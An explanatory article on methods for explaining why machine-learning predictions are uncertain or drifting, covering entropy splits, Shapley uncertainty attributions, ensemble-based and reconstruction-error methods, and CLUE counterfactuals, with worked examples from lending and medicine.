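# Explaining why a model's predictions are uncertain or drifting, and what such explanations can honestly claim

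## What model uncertainty and drift are, and what an explanation of them can be about

Machine-learning models estimate outcomes from data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis. A model usually expresses its estimate as probabilities, and it is uncertain when these are spread over several answers. Models in service also receive data that change over time, and their outputs or accuracy change too. Engineers call this drift. Researchers have developed methods to explain why a prediction is uncertain or why a model has drifted, but there is less work on these questions than on explaining the predictions themselves. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had paid uncertainty little attention, and *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues,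 2026) describes explaining shifting data as a neglected problem that is now gaining attention.

Upstart, a US company, runs a marketplace where AI models price and approve consumer loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, and 91% of the loans go through without human involvement. Upstart (2025) reported a conversion rate of 20.6% for the third quarter of 2025, up from 16.3% a year earlier. This rate is the number of loans made divided by the number of rate inquiries the company considers legitimate, so it also reflects people who turn down an offer. The rate was higher in the second quarter of 2025, at 23.9%. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the chief executive, Dave Girouard, said it fell because the models had cut approvals and raised interest rates in response to macroeconomic signals.

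If the model gives one applicant on such a platform a 50% chance of repaying, a loan officer may want to know why it is unsure about this person. The officer's managers may want to know why the share of successful applications has changed. Answering either question requires some definitions first.

### How uncertain a prediction is

Predictive uncertainty is how far a model's predicted distribution spreads over the possible answers. For a choice among classes the usual measure is Shannon entropy:

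H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p(y) is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is measured in bits. A prediction of 50% repayment and 50% default has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers; a 90/10 prediction has about 0.47 bits, and a 100/0 prediction has none. For numerical predictions, such as the output of a wind farm, variance measures uncertainty instead.

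A prediction with low entropy can still be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each borrower in a group a 90% chance of repaying, about nine in ten of them should repay. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that when a model is 95% confident in a wrong class, nobody has a reason to step in. One such error does not show poor calibration, since a well-calibrated model is wrong in about one in twenty of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence.

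Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data would not remove. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists measurement error, physical randomness and inputs that do not determine the outcome among the causes. Researchers attribute epistemic uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with car sales. An 80% chance that an established car beats its quarterly target reflects market fluctuations, whereas a 20% chance for a newly launched car may itself be unreliable, because there is little sales history to base it on.

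A single probability cannot separate the two. A 50% chance of repayment might describe a kind of borrower whose behaviour really is a coin toss, or a kind of borrower almost absent from the records. The common remedy is an ensemble, several versions of a model whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The versions may be the trees of a random forest, or copies of a neural network that engineers train separately; training is expensive, and Wimmer and colleagues put the usual number of networks at five to ten. Write p₁ to p_M for the predictions of the M members and p̄ for their average. Then:

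Total uncertainty = H(p̄)

Aleatoric part = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of their individual predictions. The remainder comes from differences between those predictions, so it is zero when all the members give the same probabilities.

| Member A (repay/default) | Member B (repay/default) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
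|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The applicant sees the same 50% in every row. The formulas imply that collecting more loan records would not help if both members give 50/50, but should remove the uncertainty if one is certain of repayment and the other is certain of default. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating the two parts separately, advises reading such disagreement simply as high epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement does not justify concluding that this borrower's behaviour contains no randomness.

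Variance can be split in a similar way. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) defines the epistemic part as the variance of the members' means and the aleatoric part as the average of their variances. If two members forecast 40 and 60 megawatts, each with a variance of 25, the epistemic part is 100, the aleatoric part is 25 and the total is 125. Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the formulas measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Explanation methods such as that of Watson and colleagues nevertheless start from these formulas.

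### How data and predictions shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives, and drift is a shift that happens over time. Data can also differ between places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested one sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that its performance varied considerably between institutions.

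*DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), a checklist for building reliable models, defines the common kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs X change, while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome Y given the input, stays the same. The paper's example is a screening model for diabetic eye disease that learned from sharp images and then receives blurrier ones. In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. This happens when an animal classifier is moved to a continent with a different mix of species. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same. Models of consumer spending faced this when Covid-19 led customers with the same profile to spend differently than before.

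These kinds of drift overlap. Suppose that 80% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom, as do 20% of patients without the disease. If the disease becomes more common, rising from 10% to 30% of patients, while those symptom rates stay the same, this is label shift. But the chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease rises from 31% to 63%, so P(Y|X) has changed as well. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, count any change in P(Y|X) as concept drift, so by their definition this example is both. They add that the kinds rarely occur alone in practice. Some authors use "concept drift" for any drift.

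Prediction shift is a change in a model's average output between two sets of data. Bewley and colleagues write it as μ_Q − μ_P, the mean prediction on the new data minus the mean prediction on the old. Examples are a change in a bank's approval rate or a hospital's rate of diagnosis. Prediction shift can occur without any loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also fall when there is no prediction shift. If concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, a fixed model's average output stays the same even if it makes more errors.

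*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports a large prediction shift at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An earlier version of the same sepsis model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 case, and for 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the increase. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether the alerts had become less reliable or a larger share of patients warranted them.

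Drift and uncertainty are loosely linked. Unfamiliar inputs tend to make the members of an ensemble disagree, but they don't always. For example, engineers might fit a loan model to people earning between $20,000 and $80,000, in which the odds of repayment rise with income. If a form gives an income of $800,000, perhaps because of a typing error, the model extends the trend and predicts repayment with near certainty. Ensemble members that learned the same trend do the same, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty stays close to zero. Seedat and colleagues describe failures of this kind, in which a model on shifted data is wrong and overconfident without any warning. Concept drift is even harder to detect from uncertainty, because a fixed model's entropy depends only on the input and the model. If only the outcomes change, the entropy of every prediction stays the same. A model can also be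 very uncertain without any drift, if the outcome was always close to a coin toss.

### Attributions and counterfactuals

Most of the methods produce either attributions or counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution is a list of numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed to a model's output, and an uncertainty attribution does the same for the model's uncertainty. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model behaves differently. For the applicant at 50%, it might be an otherwise identical person with two years of credit history instead of three months, for whom the model gives 90/10. Both kinds are usually post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has produced its output.

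Many attributions rest on the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games that divides a total among factors by averaging what each adds across all combinations of the others. Let n be the number of factors and v(S) the value of the total when only the factors in the set S are in play. The share of factor c is:

φ(c) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of the other factors. The second bracket is the change from adding c to S, and the first is a weight that makes the sum an average of these changes over all possible orders of adding the factors.

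Suppose a bank's approval rate has risen from 40% to 60%, and two things have changed among its applicants: more have jobs, and fewer of those with jobs earn low wages. The analyst runs the model on mixtures of the old and new data. With only the change in employment, the approval rate would be 45%; with only the change in wages, 48%; and with both, 60%. Employment therefore adds 5 points if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 8.5. Wages add 8 or 15 points, for an average of 11.5. The two shares sum to the full 20-point rise. But neither share is the effect of making that change alone, because the two changes reinforce each other and the Shapley value splits the extra 7 points equally between them.

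The same arithmetic applies to a single prediction, with the applicant's features as the factors. The analyst must decide what the model's output is when a feature is "absent". The common choice, which Watson and colleagues give, is to keep the features in S at the applicant's values and average the output over the other features' values in the data. To attribute uncertainty, researchers let v(S) stand for an entropy or a variance instead of the prediction. Because n features have 2ⁿ combinations, more than a billion for 30 features, in practice programs use a sample of them or exploit the structure of the model.

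### What an explanation can be about

"The model is unsure because the applicant's credit history is short" can be read in at least three ways. It can be a claim about the model's input-output behaviour, that entering a longer history lowers the entropy of the prediction. Anyone who can run the model can check this. It can be a claim about the model's internal computation, the operations that turned this application into a 50% prediction. Or it can be a claim about the world that produces the data, where people with short histories may repay unpredictably, or may seldom have received loans and so left few records.

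Evidence for one reading is weak evidence for another. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one, and another can calculate n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs match for every n, so studying inputs and outputs cannot show which method is running. The model's behaviour may also fail to match the world. Lengthening the history on the form may lower the entropy even if a longer history would not make this person's repayments more predictable.

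Explaining Upstart's fall in conversion, its chief technology officer, Paul Gu, said that the tightening partly reflected "irreducible volatility in the outside world" and partly the model's design and sampling variance. He did not say how much of the fall each caused, and American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who found the explanation confusing. Academic usage is unsettled too. Löfström and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that combine uncertainty with explanation and found no consensus on what counts as an uncertainty-aware explanation.

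An explanation can also convince people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they clarify that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about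 cases such as a judge relying on a prediction of reoffending and mistaking a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and so misrepresents it somewhere, but it may still be faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Researchers disagree about how to test this. A faithfulness test is not enough to support a claim about the world, because an explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong about borrowers.

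Some researchers trace a prediction's uncertainty to the input, using attributions or a nearby input on which the model is confident. Others treat drift as a change in the data and describe how the new data differ from the old, regardless of the model. Bewley and colleagues explain drift by its effect on a particular model, as does *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which looks for changes in the model's feature attributions. Work on language models has raised the possibility that a model can state the reasons for its uncertainty. Some researchers hold that an explanation must come from the model's own computation, because a post hoc explanation may match the model's outputs but misdescribe how it produces them.

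## The view that uncertainty can be traced to the input

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, describe a screening model that wrongly gave a 71-year-old man a positive result for lung cancer. The prediction had a high uncertainty score of 0.916, which their method divided among the entries in his record: 0.48 for being a smoker, 0.24 for his sex, 0.11 for drinking alcohol, 0.07 for his age and very little for the rest. An oncologist who saw these figures concluded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was too coarse and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, whereas the score alone could only have indicated a need for caution.

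Researchers trace uncertainty to the input so that users know what to check and developers know what data to collect. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) imagine a data scientist who finds that a loan model is uncertain about borrowers from certain groups and gathers more records from them. More records help if the uncertainty is epistemic, but if it is aleatoric, the developer needs a better measurement, such as the number of cigarettes a person smokes each day.

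Antorán and colleagues also argue that when a model is unsure, explaining its prediction is of little use, so they would explain the uncertainty instead. The prediction may well be wrong, and it may depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of the network's weights, than on anything in the input.

### Slopes

Stefan Depeweg and colleagues made an early attempt in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value, so networks drawn from these distributions act as an ensemble. The method measures how steeply the uncertainty changes when one feature changes slightly, and averages this over a test set:

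I(i) = (1/N) Σ |∂H(xₙ)/∂xₙᵢ|

The sum runs over the N test inputs, H(xₙ) is the uncertainty of the prediction for input n, and the fraction is the slope of that uncertainty with respect to feature i. A large I(i) means small changes in feature i tend to change the uncertainty a lot.

The average describes the model's general behaviour and gives no reason for its doubt about one applicant. Using the slopes for a single applicant fails just where the model is least sure. With two possible answers, the slope of the entropy is

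∂H/∂xᵢ = log₂((1 − p)/p) × ∂p/∂xᵢ

where p is the predicted probability of repayment. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so every feature gets a slope of zero. The entropy is at its peak there, and a small step in any direction barely changes it.

Another problem with images is that changing the pixels can lower the uncertainty without explaining it. Antorán and colleagues took an ambiguous digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed its pixels in the direction that lowered the entropy fastest. The network became confident, but the change only added what looked like noise, some of it in pixels that are blank in every digit, so it didn't show what was wrong with the handwriting.

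### Dividing up entropy with Shapley values

Shapley values compare the uncertainty with and without a feature's actual value, so they don't need slopes. Watson and colleagues use a small example to show why the usual Shapley attributions, which divide up the prediction, don't explain uncertainty. Two inputs X and Z vary independently between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and variance Z². The best prediction of Y is X, so X receives all the credit, even though Z determines how far Y is likely to fall from the prediction. If v(S) stands for the average variance instead, Z receives the credit. The average of Z² is 0.33, so when Z = 0.9 and the variance is 0.81, Z receives the difference of 0.48 and X receives nothing.

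For entropy, there are two natural ways to define v(S), and they can give very different answers:

v_H(S) = the entropy of Y when only the features in S are known

v_H*(S) = the average entropy of the model's full predictions, over inputs that share the applicant's values for S

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a job, and 90% of those with a job repay but only 10% of those without one. The entropy for an applicant with a job is 0.47 bits. Under v_H, this is compared with the entropy when the bank knows nothing about the applicant. The chance of repayment is then 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, so employment receives −0.53 bits. Under v_H*, it is compared with the average entropy across applicants, which is also 0.47 bits, so employment receives zero. The v_H attribution measures how much the bank's uncertainty changes when it learns that the applicant has a job, while the v_H*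 attribution measures how much harder or easier having a job makes this applicant to predict than the average applicant.

Knowing a feature's value can also raise the entropy. In another example from Watson and colleagues, four in five cases have a certain feature. The chance of an outcome is 75% for those cases and 50% for the rest, so the overall chance is 70%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Learning that a case lacks the feature raises the entropy to 1 bit.

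Watson and colleagues use v_H* in all their experiments because they want to explain entropy rather than information. It is also easier to compute. It only needs an uncertainty estimate for complete inputs, while v_H needs the distribution of Y for every subset of features, which could mean training a new estimator for each one. But their main theorem doesn't cover v_H*. They prove that under v_H and three related functions, a feature's contribution to a set S is zero for every input exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what S provides. This fails for v_H* in the bank example, where employment is the only feature that predicts repayment but its attribution is zero for everyone. A developer who dropped features because their v_H* attributions were zero could remove the best predictor.

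The method did well in tests with a known answer. Watson and colleagues adapted a standard benchmark by Jerome Friedman so that, of ten features, X₁ to X₅ controlled only the variance of the outcome and X₆ to X₁₀ only its mean. They fitted one model of boosted decision trees to the outcome and a second to the logarithm of the first model's squared errors, then computed Shapley values for both. In the model of the errors, the middle 90% of attributions ran from −0.477 to 1.025 for X₄ and from −0.041 to 0.057 for X₆. In the model of the mean, the range was −0.094 to 0.096 for X₄ and −4.310 to 2.203 for X₆. In a version with more training data but half of all feature values deleted, the attributions still scored 0.682 at ranking the important features above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

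The method was also tested on four public datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar signals. In each, after a little noise was added to one randomly chosen feature of the test data, that feature received unusually large attributions, positive or negative. This supports using the method to find the source of a covariate shift, but only in an easy case. Real shifts usually change many related features at once, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

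Watson and colleagues add a statistical guarantee based on conformal prediction, which uses past results to build intervals that contain new results at a known rate. They fit the model on half of the data, compute a feature's attributions on the other half, and cut off the lowest and highest 5%. The attribution for a new case will fall within the range that remains at least 90% of the time on average, though the rate can be lower for particular kinds of case. If the interval is narrow and includes zero, the feature may be uninformative, but they warn that a narrow interval is not sufficient evidence of this. The method is of little use for images, because a given pixel means something different in each picture.

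The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't hold under drift. It covers only where the attributions will fall, so even a useless method that always gave every feature zero would satisfy it.

### What to put in place of an absent feature

Every Shapley calculation needs values for the features outside the set S. The analyst draws these values from a reference distribution, and the choice of distribution can change the result. Suppose age and credit history always go together in a bank's records. Half the applicants are young with short histories, and half are older with long ones. The model ignores age. The entropy of its prediction is 1 bit for short histories and 0.2 bits for long ones, an average of 0.6, so the entropy for a young applicant with a short history is 0.4 bits above average.

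If the analyst draws the absent features independently of the known ones, knowing only the applicant's age leaves the entropy at 0.6 bits, and the credit history receives the whole 0.4-bit increase. If the analyst instead draws only credit histories that occur among people of the applicant's age, all of them are short. Knowing the age alone then raises the entropy to 1 bit, and the two features receive 0.2 bits each.

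*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues, argues that the right choice between independent draws and draws that respect the correlations depends on the application. Independent draws are true to the model, because a feature that the model never uses gets no credit. Draws that respect the correlations are true to the data, in which age does carry information about how unsure the model will be. A developer debugging the model should not have to investigate age if the model ignores it. Someone who wants to know which customers the model serves poorly may find it useful to learn that they are the young ones. Other researchers would go further and use knowledge of which features cause which.

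The drawback of independent draws is that they can produce impossible people, such as 19-year-olds with thirty years of credit history. The model has to extrapolate to these cases, and Watson and colleagues advise caution with the resulting attributions. I expect the problem to be worse for epistemic uncertainty than for ordinary predictions.

Ensemble members tend to disagree about inputs unlike their training data, so artificial applicants can raise the average disagreement to which the method compares a real applicant's. This can make an unusual applicant look ordinary.

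Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user. In a simulation with four features, they compared several methods of filling in absent values. Methods that accounted for correlations tended to do better when the correlations were strong, but no method was best in every case. Watson and colleagues defined the correct answer using averages that respect the correlations, so the simulation cannot show which definition to prefer.

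### Attributing disagreement within an ensemble

Shapley methods need only the uncertainty estimate, whatever produced it. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, instead make use of the structure of an ensemble. They explain s², the variance of the members' predictions, which is the epistemic part of the variance split. They attribute each member's prediction to the features with an ordinary method, then calculate how these attributions vary together across the members:

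R(i, j) = Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is a member's attribution for feature i. The result is a grid with one entry for each pair of features. The diagonal entries R(i, i) measure how much the members differ over feature i alone. An entry off the diagonal is negative if members that give more credit to one feature give less to the other.

The grid uses pairs of features because a variance consists of products of predictions, and multiplying two sums over features gives a sum over pairs of features. For the entries of the grid to add up to s² exactly, each member's attributions must add up to its prediction, and the attribution of a sum of such products must equal the sum of their attributions. Bley and colleagues assume the second condition in deriving the grid. When both conditions hold, the entries add up to s² because the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances.

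Take an ensemble of two members and an input with two features. One member attributes 2 to the first feature and −1 to the second, and the other attributes 0 and 1. Both members predict 1, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty. The grid is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The four entries add up to zero, as they should. But a grid for hundreds of features is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways of reducing it to one number per feature. One keeps only the diagonal, which here gives each feature an uncertainty of 1 although the prediction has none. The other adds up each row, which gives both features zero. If the members are linear models and a developer sets feature 1 to zero to remove the uncertainty that the diagonal assigns to it, the members' predictions become −1 and 1 and the variance rises from 0 to 1.

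Despite this, the diagonal generally did better in tests by Bley and colleagues. They removed features from the most to the least important according to each explanation, replaced them with plausible values, and measured how fast the variance fell. They used ensembles of ten neural networks and tested the 100 most uncertain cases in each of seven datasets. Lower scores are better. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, the diagonal scored 0.269 on average and the row sums 0.284. Applying LRP directly to the variance scored 0.288, sampled Shapley values 0.303 and slopes 0.482. The diagonal was best or joint best on six of the seven datasets, and sampled Shapley values were best on the seventh.

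Bley and colleagues suggest that the entries for pairs apply only near the original input and become unreliable as more features are removed. Choosing very uncertain cases may also have helped, since this would exclude cases in which the members' differences cancel out. The diagonal also cannot show that a feature makes the model more certain, because variances are never negative.

Bley and colleagues ran an experiment with photographs of celebrities that is close to the data scientist's task Antorán and colleagues imagined. They trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female without showing it any pictures of people in eyeglasses. On test pictures with eyeglasses, the explanation attributed much of the uncertainty to the eyeglasses. After further training on the missing pictures, that share fell and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. The same happened with hats, where accuracy rose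 from 98.0% to 98.3%. However, they examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most after the further training, where the missing feature was most likely to be the cause. They also knew what was missing because they had removed it. The experiment shows that the method can find a gap of this kind, but not how often a developer would recognise one they didn't already know about.

A second application shows how easily an explanation of a model turns into a claim about the world. Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble to forecast German electricity prices and examined three days in February 2020, when a storm produced exceptional amounts of wind power. The explanation attributed the ensemble's uncertainty to high renewable production, low demand and the combination of the two around midnight. Bley and colleagues proposed that the gap between demand and renewable production drives price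 volatility, and found that the ensemble's variance tended to be higher when this gap was small. But that variance measures disagreement between networks, which may have disagreed because their 2019 training data contained few such days. Prices during a storm could in principle be quite predictable once a model had been trained on enough storms.

### Explaining a predicted variance

A model can also estimate the noise in the outcome directly. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give a neural network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it to minimise

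Σ [ log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² ]

If the squared errors for one kind of input average 25, the loss is smallest when the predicted variance σ² is also 25, so the network learns to predict the size of its own errors. Training can be unstable, so the mean is trained first and the variance is added afterwards. This also lets a developer add a variance output to an existing model without starting again. Because the variance is an output of the network, any attribution method can explain it.

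Iversen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 75 features, of which five controlled the noise and the other 70 the mean. For the 200 most uncertain cases, all three versions of their method ranked the five noise features highest. Watson and colleagues' method found three of the five on average. Iversen and colleagues also tested Antorán and colleagues' Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), which searches for a similar input on which the model is more certain. CLUE found about four of the five in the most uncertain cases but almost none in randomly chosen ones.

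The comparison is not entirely fair. Iversen and colleagues ran the method of Watson and colleagues on decision trees and the other methods on a neural network, so part of the gap may come from the models. CLUE is also meant for uncertain inputs and has little to change when the model is already sure. But even in the most uncertain cases, CLUE assigned only 8% of its total attribution to the five noise features, barely more than the 7% they would have received from an equal split across all 75 features. The best version of the variance method assigned them 54%.

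The choice of attribution method mattered as much as the choice of output. Iversen and colleagues made pictures containing two MNIST digits, a white one that set the mean of the outcome and a grey one that set its standard deviation, so a good explanation of the variance should highlight the grey digit. They applied three methods to the variance output of the same kind of network. LRP placed 94% of its attribution on the grey digit, and an approximation of Shapley values placed 54% there. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a line from a baseline image to the actual one, placed only 38% on the grey digit and 62% on the white one.

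Iversen and colleagues added the noise in these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that real noise can be more complicated. They also perturbed the three features that each method ranked highest and checked whether the predicted variance became a worse guide to the size of the errors. It did for their method on a dataset of 13,750 aircraft-control records. On data about 1,599 red wines, the perturbation had no clear effect for any method, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of learning a variance from so little data.

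The method explains only aleatoric uncertainty. A network can predict a small variance for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, and an accurate explanation of that variance would not show that the applicant is unfamiliar. Iversen and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside methods for epistemic uncertainty, such as the one by Bley and colleagues.

### Reconstruction error as the uncertainty

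The figures for the smoker come from a different kind of score. The predictor of Wang and colleagues has two parts: an encoder that compresses the patient's record and a head that makes the prediction from the compressed version. They train an additional network, the decoder, to rebuild the original record from the compressed one. The Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE) is the total error of this reconstruction:

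RUE = Σ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is the actual value of feature j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt one. The idea is that the decoder will do badly on patients unlike those in the training data, and that the predictor will too. A second version, egRUE, multiplies each feature's error by a weight wⱼ that reflects how much the prediction depends on that feature:

egRUE = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

The weights add up to one and come from expected gradients, an attribution method that averages slopes over many training cases. If two features have errors of 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the score is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50.

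The explanation is exact because the score is already a sum with one term per feature, whereas an entropy would first have to be divided among the features. But it explains only the score, and the decoder that determines the score plays no part in the prediction. For example, half the patients with a very common kind of record might develop cancer. The decoder can rebuild such a record easily, so the score will be low, although a good predictor would put the chance of cancer at 50%. RUE can also be too high, because the encoder may discard details that don't matter for the prediction, and the decoder then fails to rebuild them. The weights in egRUE correct for this by giving zero weight to a feature that the predictor ignores.

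For the smoker, the 0.48 means that the decoder rebuilt his smoking status badly and that the prediction depends on it. This is plausible for a man whose diet and weight were otherwise healthy. The number drew attention to smoking, but it does not measure whether a yes-or-no entry records enough detail. The oncologist used medical knowledge to conclude that the entry was too coarse.

The results are consistent with egRUE measuring how unfamiliar an input is. Wang and colleagues tested how well various scores distinguished eye scans like those in the training data from scans of the same conditions in another collection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, egRUE reached 0.961 and the best alternative 0.742. Its advantage was smaller or absent when they compared the scores with the predictor's actual errors on patient records. For lung cancer, egRUE had a correlation of 0.688 with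 the errors, and plain entropy had 0.676. For colorectal cancer, entropy did better, with a correlation of 0.703 to egRUE's 0.602.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the score. The proof assumes networks with only invertible linear layers. Practical networks are not linear, and their encoders usually discard information. If an encoder could be inverted, an ideal decoder would rebuild every record perfectly and the score would always be zero. Such a bound also cannot hold when outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records get the same prediction and the same score, but if only one develops cancer, the prediction can be nearly right for one and badly wrong for the other.

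### Searching for a similar input on which the model is sure

Attributions divide the uncertainty among the features that are present in the input. Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a missing feature, such as the stroke that would turn an ambiguous digit into a clear 9. Antorán and colleagues designed CLUE to find the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the prediction certain.

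To keep the changes realistic, they train a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and can turn such codes back into inputs. CLUE searches among the codes instead of changing the input directly. It looks for the code z that minimises

L(z) = H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where x₀ is the original input, x(z) is the input that the decoder produces from z, H is the model's uncertainty about it and d is a weighted distance. In the main experiments d is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, which favours explanations that change few of them.

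The search starts from z, the latent code of the original input. At each step the program decodes z, calculates the uncertainty and the distance, and adjusts z in the direction that reduces their total. It stops after at most 35 steps, or earlier if progress stalls, and the final decoded input is the explanation. The predicted class can change during the search. Antorán and colleagues can add a penalty for such changes, but a strong penalty usually leaves more of the uncertainty in place.

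It is hard to check whether a counterfactual has removed a real source of uncertainty, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a real dataset. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained another generative model on real data, treated it as the truth and drew artificial data from it. They trained a Bayesian neural network and CLUE's autoencoder on the artificial data, then generated counterfactuals for the inputs with uncertain predictions. Because they could calculate the true entropy of any input, they could check whether a counterfactual was really less ambiguous or only lowered the network's uncertainty estimate. For epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the network rather than the data, they measured how much the network's prediction error fell.

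They compared CLUE with a single step along the slope of the uncertainty and with U-FIDO, their adaptation of a method that selects some features and replaces them with the values expected from the others. The scores combine the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and zero is best:

| Dataset (number of features) | Uncertainty | Slope | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results (4) | Epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
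| | Aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reoffending (7) | Epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | Epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | Epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| MNIST digits (784) | Epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

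CLUE and U-FIDO each win four of the ten comparisons. U-FIDO does better on the smallest dataset and CLUE does better on the images. This fits Antorán and colleagues' explanation that searching among latent codes helps when there are many features. In a second comparison, they measured how typical the counterfactuals were of the data instead of how far they had moved. They report that CLUE did best in eight of ten tasks, but their published numbers show six wins and one three-way tie.

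The artificial world is a kind of autoencoder, so it might favour methods that use one. Antorán and colleagues reply that CLUE and U-FIDO would benefit equally. They also repeated the comparison on real data, using the network's own uncertainty and the distance to the nearest training case. On MNIST, CLUE removed slightly more uncertainty than the slope method and stayed much closer to the training data. On the credit data, the slope method removed more uncertainty on average (0.224 against 0.147) and also stayed closer to the training data, although CLUE had the better average ratio of uncertainty removed to distance. In a separate user study, people who saw CLUE's examples were better at predicting when the network would be unsure.

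The autoencoder is also CLUE's main weakness. When Antorán and colleagues used a small one on MNIST, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit made the network much more confident about it before any search began. The autoencoder had removed whatever was odd about the handwriting. The resulting explanations highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce, and those details did not reflect the network's uncertainty. Larger autoencoders preserved more of the oddities and led to smaller, more relevant changes.

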